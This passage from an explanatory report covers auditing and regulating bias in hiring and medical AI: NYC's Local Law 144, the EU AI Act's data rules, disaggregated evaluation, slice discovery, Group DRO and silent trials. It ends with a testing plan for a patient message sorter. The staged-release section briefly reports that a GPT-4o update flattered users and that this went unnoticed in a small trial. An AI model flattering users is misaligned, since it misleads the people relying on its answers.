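The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out these bias audits for employers.)

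The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used in the audit. The companies came from researchers' lists of those that had already published audits, so this review could not have caught an employer that had not published one.

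The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows this.

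Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert for companies, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though most of the recent initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but does not change private employers' duties.

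### An audit of the whole hiring process

Galdón-Clavell's study shows what an auditor can find with records from more of the hiring process. Her firm, Eticas, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's public job agency. Staff there search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send employers a shortlist. Overall, outcomes for women and men were statistically indistinguishable. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the rate of men, just below the four-fifths threshold.

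The data covered five years and contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Their absence may reflect a separate service for older people or a gap in the records, rather than thousands of individual rejections. An audit that looked only at people already in the system would have missed it, because it would have had no one that age to count.

Even this audit could not determine how much of the gap came from the software. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks candidates, and the agency kept no record of the people each search left out. The agency's staff also chose the search terms and made the shortlists without written criteria.

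### The European duty to use representative data

The European Union's AI Act is meant to prevent some of these problems earlier, by regulating the data. Article 10 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring. It requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, with suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, and identify gaps in the data.

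The message sorter's developer would first have to say where it plans to sell the program. If it plans to sell to clinics where 30% of patients write English as a second language, a collection in which they write 5% of the messages would be hard to defend. If patients in those clinics dictate messages, the collection should include dictated ones. Under Article 10, developers must also state what their data is supposed to measure. A developer that used spending to represent medical need would have to write that assumption down, so a reviewer could at least question it.

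The word "representative" doesn't settle whether a test set should match the patient population or include enough people from each group to measure errors reliably. The company's test, with 40 messages from patients over 85, had the right proportions but could reveal only a very large gap in error rates. Adding a few hundred more of their messages would make the test set less representative in the everyday sense but much more useful. Article 10's requirement for suitable statistical properties seems to support adding them, but the article gives no numbers and doesn't require equal error rates.

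Checking for bias often requires information that developers are reluctant to hold. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission removes a legal obstacle, but developers still lack any information that people never gave. In the Barcelona records, 24% of entries had no gender and 14.5% had no country of origin.

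These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems in areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Ragnedda and Ruiu write that the delay gives officials time to complete the standards and guidance, and could be used to improve the assessments. Until the new dates, a developer can sell a high-risk system in Europe without meeting Article 10, though discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

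### Complaints, incident reports and lawsuits

Once a system is in use, regulators often depend on complaints from the people it harms. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that as of September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began, New York had received no complaints under its hiring law. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told the news service that rejected applicants don't learn why they were rejected, and that many hear nothing.

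An explanation might not help rejected applicants much. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. Of every 100 applicants from the second group, 55 are turned down, but 40 would have been turned down even at the first group's rate. The unequal treatment accounts for the other 15, and none of the 55 can tell whether they are among those 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, about 170 applicants from each group would have to find one another and compare results.

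Levine (2026) writes of personalised prices in *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*: "The company sees everyone while each of us sees only ourselves." Shoppers who can't see one another's prices can't tell whether they share a grievance, and the same is true of job applicants.

People can discover a failure by themselves when it affects everyone in a group. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled a case with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had exposed the rule by sending two applications identical except for the date of birth. The same test would reveal little about a tool that only favours younger people, because two applications could get different answers for many other reasons.

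A lawsuit can give outsiders access to records that applicants don't have. Derek Mobley, who says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software, sued Workday in 2023. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Applicants can't sue under New York's hiring law, so they have to rely on general discrimination law.

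The federal government has also become less likely to bring cases based on statistics. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to complaints about neutral practices that produce unequal results, the kind of results an impact ratio measures. Some states have moved the other way. In Illinois, an employer's use of AI that has a discriminatory effect has been a civil rights violation since January 2026, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

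Manufacturers of medical devices must report serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for 691 AI devices. Of these reports, 458 described malfunctions, 30 described injuries and one described a death. All the reports concerned 36 devices. The other 655 may be safe, but their mistakes may also be hard to recognise. If a program misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, nobody has an incident to report. When the tumour is found later, it may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and one hospital may see too few such cases to notice that they come mostly from one group.

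### The case against heavier rules

Businesses object that rules like these cost too much for the protection they provide. Tomkowitz (2026) made this case to New York's city council on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. Tomkowitz was opposing a new package of AI bills, not the hiring law, and argued that broad definitions would cover routine software, that small firms would struggle with overlapping rules, and that the city should set clear standards before enforcing them.

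The cost of compliance may be modest for many products. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance, or about 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The Commission made these forecasts before developers had any experience of the rules, and the burden is heavier for a firm that sells only a few copies. Cost can be a serious obstacle when tests need human volunteers, as experts warned about the proposed trials of pulse oximeters.

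Regulators can make audits cheaper for small firms by letting them pool data. A small employer in New York can use an audit based on other companies' applicants instead of collecting enough data of its own, but that audit may contain no information about how the employer uses the hiring tool.

Experience in New York supports the Chamber's demand for clear standards, though it isn't necessarily an argument for fewer rules. An impact ratio compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's, so it should never exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

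Critics of the technology worry that audits become a formality. One auditor in New York declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its goal can certify an unfair policy, such as using predicted costs to choose which patients get extra nursing.

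Published audits still let outsiders check the work. Gerchick and colleagues could find the low impact ratios and the random scores only because employers had to post their results. Publicity can also lead to improvements, as it seems to have done after *Gender Shades*. No one knows whether New York's law has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that its design makes this impossible to measure.

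From October 2027, employers in Connecticut must tell applicants about any automated tools they use but need not audit them, Cunningham and Witt report. Courts may consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test, though they need not publish the results. The notice to applicants need not include the selection rates that would show whether a tool treats their group differently.

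## Methods for finding group failures, and how well they work

Regulators and auditors mostly see what developers have chosen to measure. Developers looking for group failures usually start by reporting test results separately for each group, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation.

### Comparing groups chosen in advance

Comparing a system's performance across groups requires test cases with correct answers and a record of who belongs to which group. The comparison produces a score and a confidence interval for each group. The team should name the groups before it sees any results. Good candidates are groups that will appear often in use, groups that mistakes would harm most, and groups that don't fit the designers' assumptions.

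Many teams then set a release rule for worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the system does worst. Suppose a program is right 93% of the time for each of eight groups, and the company tests 200 cases from each. Scores vary by chance, so the lowest of the eight will be about 90.4% on average. If the rule requires at least 90% in every group, the program has about a 30% chance of failing, although it has no weak group. A program that is right only 88% of the time for one group would still reach 90% in that group nearly one time in four. A safer rule requires the lower end of each group's confidence interval to meet the threshold, as in the FDA's draft guidance on oximeters. Under this rule, a group with too few cases fails until the company collects more.

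Choosing the best of several versions makes the measured result depend more on luck. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared an original prompt (the instruction a language model receives) with 36 alternatives for flagging toxic comments. They grouped the comments by which of eight identities they mentioned and measured each group's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic comments and on harmless ones. The best prompt raised the lowest group score by 1.9 percentage points.

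To estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce, they resampled the test cases 4,000 times. Each time, they subtracted every prompt's measured gain, which made all the prompts equal to the original on average, and recorded the largest remaining gain. This largest gain averaged 2.7 points. The best prompt had therefore gained less than chance would typically produce among 36 prompts no better than the original.

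Worst-group scores can also hide a real improvement. On comments in six languages, one prompt raised the score for Amharic, which had been the lowest, by 6.1 points. The German score fell slightly and became the lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting both the change in the worst-group score and the change for the group that initially scored lowest.

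Across three tasks, four prompts significantly improved results for the group that had started with the worst results. None of these gains carried over to two other language models, and two of the prompts made that group's results significantly worse on at least one of those models. A company that replaces the model in its product therefore has to repeat the group tests, even if it keeps the prompt.

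### Gaps that remain in the best possible program

A difference between groups doesn't necessarily mean that the program is badly made. Suppose the message sorter receives three kinds of message, and a given kind is equally likely to be urgent whoever sends it. The program gives the best available answer to each:

| Kind of message | Urgent | Program's answer | Accuracy | Share of messages, under 65 | Share of messages, over 85 |
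|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear emergency | 90% | Call today | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Vague symptoms | 30% | Can wait | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| Routine request | 5% | Can wait | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| All messages | | | | 92% correct | 82% correct |

Accuracy is ten points lower for patients over 85 because they send more vague messages. The extra mistakes are noise in the sense explained earlier, so more training data would not prevent them.

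Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this is the usual situation. When groups differ in their circumstances or in how often they have the condition, even the best possible model will generally have different accuracy for each. They propose a second calculation to go with the ordinary breakdown:

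unexplained gap = group's accuracy − everyone's accuracy, reweighted to match the group's mix of cases

In the example, the company would give vague messages more weight, so that they made up half of the total. Accuracy for everyone would then be 82%, and the unexplained gap would be zero. But if the program were right on only 58% of vague messages from patients over 85, accuracy for that group would be 76% and reweighted accuracy for everyone would be about 81%. The mix of messages could not explain the remaining five-point gap.

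What the tester should match depends on why the groups differ. If people with the same facts have the same risk in every group, the tester should match the groups on those facts, as in the example. If the condition looks the same in every group but is more common in one, the tester should compare samples in which it is equally common. Neither method works if the same words mean different things in different groups, as "some pain" did for second-language writers. The tester can then match people by the program's risk scores and check whether a score of 30% means a 30% risk in each group.

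Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data. The recorded facts explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted who had public health insurance. For insurance, giving the model people's race improved its predictions for nearly every group.

The calculation can also make a bad program look acceptable. If the message sorter did badly on vague messages from everybody, perhaps because it was trained on too few of them, the unexplained gap would be zero, although the fault would harm patients over 85 most. Even when the mix of messages explains a gap, patients over 85 get more wrong answers, and the company could respond by having the program ask a follow-up question when a message is vague. If the records leave people out for reasons connected with the outcome, neither the plain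 breakdown nor the adjusted one is reliable unless the tester knows how the selection happened.

### Searching for groups without labels

Slice discovery is a search for groups with high error rates when nobody has recorded who belongs to them. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed a method called GEORGE that works as follows:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
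2. For each case, take the list of numbers that the model computes just before its answer.
3. Among cases with the same correct answer, have software put those with similar lists into clusters.
4. Compare the model's accuracy from cluster to cluster.

The method relies on a model always giving the same answer to the same list of numbers. If the model does much worse on one kind of benign mole than on another, the lists for the two kinds must differ, so clustering may be able to separate them.

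On a public collection of skin lesion images, the model's overall AUC was 0.956. GEORGE separated benign lesions pictured with a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to recognise, from those without one. When the researchers left out the benign lesions with patches, the AUC fell to 0.920. In 60% of runs, GEORGE also split the benign lesions without patches into two clusters. Doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose 77% of the lesions in one cluster, compared with less than 7% in the other. The AUC was 0.872 when the only benign lesions included were those that had needed a biopsy.

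Clusters often mix a failing group with other examples. In one test, a model classified people in celebrity photographs as blond or not blond, and it did worst on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond people. In every run, one cluster contained at least 90% of these men, but they made up as little as 13% of that cluster. Accuracy in the worst cluster therefore understated the failure. The model was right on 95.7% of photographs overall and 59.1% in its worst cluster, but on only 41.1% of the blond men.

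Recent medical studies have found larger gaps with slice discovery than with recorded traits. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* used 22,281 chest X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by traits such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray, and from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered groups. In 11 of the 15, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images after a Bonferroni correction. The study formed the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, so the gaps are unlikely to be just chance.

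But statistically real clusters aren't always meaningful groups of patients. This method sorts images partly by the model's own predictions. In the worst group, the model correctly labeled 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones, which means it labeled almost every image "enlarged". Any set of images that a model labels positive will show this pattern, because the label is correct for every patient with the condition and wrong for every patient without it. The images in this group may have little in common besides a positive prediction.

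The descriptions of the groups can also mislead. In one of these clusters, the men with a high body mass index mentioned in the first section, the model found only about 10% of the true cases. Among all patients with an index above 40, it found 47%, the same as in the whole test set. The description lists traits that are unusually common in the cluster, so a hospital that sent every man with a high body mass index to a specialist would include many for whom the model works as well as it does for anyone. Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown".

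In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a cluster of 738 skin lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which a model was right only 5% of the time. Going by these numbers, the model must have raised a false alarm on at least 680 benign lesions. Their clusters matched the lesions' colour and size well but not the patients' sex.

Nobody can say how often a discovered group is real, because real data doesn't come with a list of the correct groups. Both medical studies therefore created known groups by adding a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, more often in sick patients. The method separated all four combinations of the two marks. Real differences are usually subtler, and the groups found depend on the tools used. None of the 15 groups was linked to lung disease when the researchers described the X-rays with a general-purpose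 image model, but four were when they used a medical one. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) adds that a group can be too broad to use, and reports that the top group from one method, DOMINO, contained 64% of all the model's false negatives.

A team should treat a discovered group as a hypothesis to test. An expert looks at the cases, proposes what they have in common and writes a rule for recognising it. The team then tests the system on new cases that fit the rule.

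### Training for the worst group

Once a team knows which group is failing, it can retrain the program with a different goal:

- Ordinary training makes (share of group 1 × error in group 1) + (share of group 2 × error in group 2) + … as small as possible.
- Worst-group training makes the largest of the groups' errors as small as possible.

Researchers call the second approach group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. After each batch, the software gives more weight to groups with high error, so they have more influence on the next change to the parameters. The usual version needs a group label for every training case, but GEORGE uses its clusters instead. Sohoni and colleagues report these results for the blond-hair task:

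| Training | Needs group labels | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.7% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group, with GEORGE's clusters | No | 94.8% | 52.4% |
| Worst-group, with true groups | Yes | 93.6% | 85.9% |

Training with true group labels raised accuracy for the worst group by almost 45 points and lowered overall accuracy by about two. Using clusters instead produced only a quarter of that gain. When Sohoni and colleagues formed the clusters with a large pretrained image model, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0%, but the same change worsened results on a set of bird photographs.

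*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on census records in which the pattern of education differed from the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training and 56% with Group DRO.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites several independent comparisons with mixed results, in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the special methods. They suggest that one reason is a shortage of minority cases. Developers have to choose settings, such as how long to train, by checking worst-group accuracy on data held back from training. The original papers often had plenty of minority cases for this, but a hospital may have only a handful, and the choice then depends largely on luck. In their own tests with scarce data,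 the most consistent method was one that Bender had helped develop, which adds edited images to the training set.

A gain may also depend on who is in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group between training and testing, and the worst-group accuracy of one leading method fell by about 35%.

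In the chest X-ray study, the model performed poorly on one cluster that contained many patients with pacemakers, so the researchers retrained the model with that cluster as a group. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### Silent trials, staged release and monitoring

In a silent trial, a finished program runs on live cases where it is meant to be used, but staff don't see its answers. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The program used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing, and it classified every kidney as obstructed.

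The team first suspected differences between the patients. The new patients were younger than those in the training data and differed in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format, which was JPEG for the training images and PNG for the new ones. After the team resaved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the program and tested it on a second set of new patients, where it scored at least 0.91. Amsterdam, by contrast, seems to have tested its correction on the applications that had revealed the bias.

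This failure was easy to see because it affected everybody. The trial was much less able to reveal failures in particular groups. Kwong and colleagues report that the program found all the obstructed kidneys in girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. But the data contained only six such kidneys, so the program could still miss up to 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the program's answers against what clinicians found in the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist for such trials. In it, Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the Toronto trial, says she would like silent trials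 to become mandatory. Because staff never see the program's answers, a silent trial can't show whether they would follow bad advice. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial also can't directly show whether a program saves time.

A staged release starts with a few sites or users. Amsterdam's pilot was one, and it revealed a bias that had reversed direction. OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update with a small number of users did not reveal the model's flattery, because it measured whether people liked the answers. Each stage must also last long enough to collect data on small groups. If the first clinics receive 2,000 messages a week, about 40 will come from patients over 85. Collecting 430 from this group will take almost 11 weeks, so a two-week trial would reveal very little about them.

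There is little evidence on monitoring after release. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for studies of medical AI after development and found 18, only some of which covered systems in live use. Most of the live evidence came from wealthy countries, and much of it concerned radiology. They concluded that monitoring was more useful when it was tied to a procedure for correcting problems, and that reports from users could reveal faults that performance figures did not.

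The hardest problem is that people may learn the true outcomes late or never. Once the message sorter is live, nurses phone the patients it flags, so they learn of a false alarm within minutes. But if it wrongly tells someone to wait, the clinic finds out only if the patient complains or ends up in hospital. In Toronto, doctors may follow an infant with a swollen kidney for several years, and a child the trial counted as not needing surgery might need it later.

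Clinics can track indirect measures, such as the share of each group's messages that the program flags. A sudden drop for second-language writers would suggest a new fault, but if the program had missed their emergencies from the start, the share would stay steady. User reports will also miss many of these errors. Having a nurse reread a random sample of messages marked "can wait" is more expensive, but it is the only one of these checks that measures missed emergencies directly.

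### Disagreements over the remedy

A team that has confirmed a gap and can't get better data soon could use a different cut-off score for each group. Sohoni and colleagues favour this for skin lesions, because a single cut-off based on overall results would miss more cases than intended among hard-to-diagnose lesions. Opponents object that two people with the same score would get different decisions because of their group. Separate cut-offs also require identifying each person's group. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

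The two sides may be closer than they seem when a score means different things in different groups. If a score of 30% corresponds to a 50% risk among patients over 85, the company can correct the scores and keep one cut-off for everybody. The real dispute concerns scores that are already correct. An invented program that makes both kinds of mistake at the same rates in two age groups shows why:

| | Under 65 | Over 85 |
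|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Urgent messages | 100 | 400 |
| Urgent messages flagged | 90 | 360 |
| Other messages flagged | 90 | 60 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Flags that are correct | 50% | 86% |
| Messages flagged | 18% | 42% |

The program's error rates are the same for both groups. But half of its flags are correct for younger patients, compared with six in seven for older ones, and it flags older patients' messages at more than twice the rate. If the company adjusted the program to make flags equally reliable, the error rates would no longer be equal. As long as urgent messages are more common in one group, only a perfect program could equalise both the error rates and the reliability of flags, and it would still flag the groups' messages at different rates.

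Each measure has a reasonable defence. For a patient with an emergency, the chance of being missed matters most, which favours equal false negative rates. A nurse deciding whom to phone first wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone. Equal flagging rates make most sense when the records reflect unfair treatment, as medical spending did. Pfohl and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when a model fits each group well, its scores tend to mean the same thing in every group, but its error rates tend to differ. Requiring equal error rates may therefore force a developer to make predictions worse for some people.

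Some people think it is plainly wrong to equalize error rates by making results worse for the better-served group. If a program misses 5% of urgent messages in one group and 10% in another, raising the 5% rate to 10% harms patients and helps nobody. Supporters of strict equality reply that a company will tolerate the 10% rate indefinitely unless the gap has consequences for the company. In the blond-hair task, accepting slightly worse overall results greatly improved results for the worst-performing group, which is much easier to defend than a loss that helps no one.

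A third option is to use the program only for people it works well on and have human staff handle the rest. The chest X-ray researchers recommend sending patients to a specialist if they belong to a group on which the program performs poorly. This avoids the program's mistakes on those patients, but they may wait longer, and someone has to recognise the group before the program is used.

### A plan for the message sorter

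The company from the first section could combine these methods before it sells its program to new clinics.

1. It names four groups: second-language writers, patients over 85, people who dictate their messages, and people writing on someone else's behalf. Its old collection has nothing usable from the last two, so it recruits clinics that receive such messages.
2. It collects 430 urgent messages from each group, enough to tell a false negative rate of 5% from one of 10%. If 40% of messages are urgent, this takes 1,075 messages per group, or 4,300 in total. Two nurses label each message separately, which takes about 143 hours at a minute per label. An interpreter phones some of the second-language writers to check that the nurses understood them.
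3. It writes down the release rule before the test. The program may miss no more than 30 of the 430 urgent messages in any group, which keeps the upper end of the confidence interval just below 10%. It may also flag no more than 20% of the messages that can wait, since it could otherwise pass by flagging everyone.
4. It runs slice discovery on other labelled messages, and a nurse reads the worst clusters. If they suggest a fifth group, the company collects new messages from that group and applies the same rule.
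5. It runs a silent trial at three new clinics. Nurses still assess every message themselves, so the company can count missed emergencies as well as false alarms.
6. It releases the program to those clinics first. Each month, a nurse rereads 100 "can wait" messages from each group.

A program that actually misses 10% of one group's urgent messages would pass the rule for that group only about 2% of the time. An acceptable program that misses 5% in each of the four groups would pass in all of them about 89% of the time. Using 285 urgent messages per group would cut the company's labelling by about a third, but the acceptable program would then pass in all four groups only about 58% of the time.

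The monthly check is less precise. If the program flags 10% of the messages that can wait, about four of the 100 reread messages will be urgent when its false negative rate is 5%, seven when it is 10% and 13 when it is 20%. The company therefore combines several months of results to detect a small decline, but if the nurse finds ten urgent messages in one month, that group's messages go back to the nurses. The clinic's medical director can order the change without asking the company. The nurse also rereads 100 messages a month from patients outside the four groups, in case the program is failing a group that the company didn't name.
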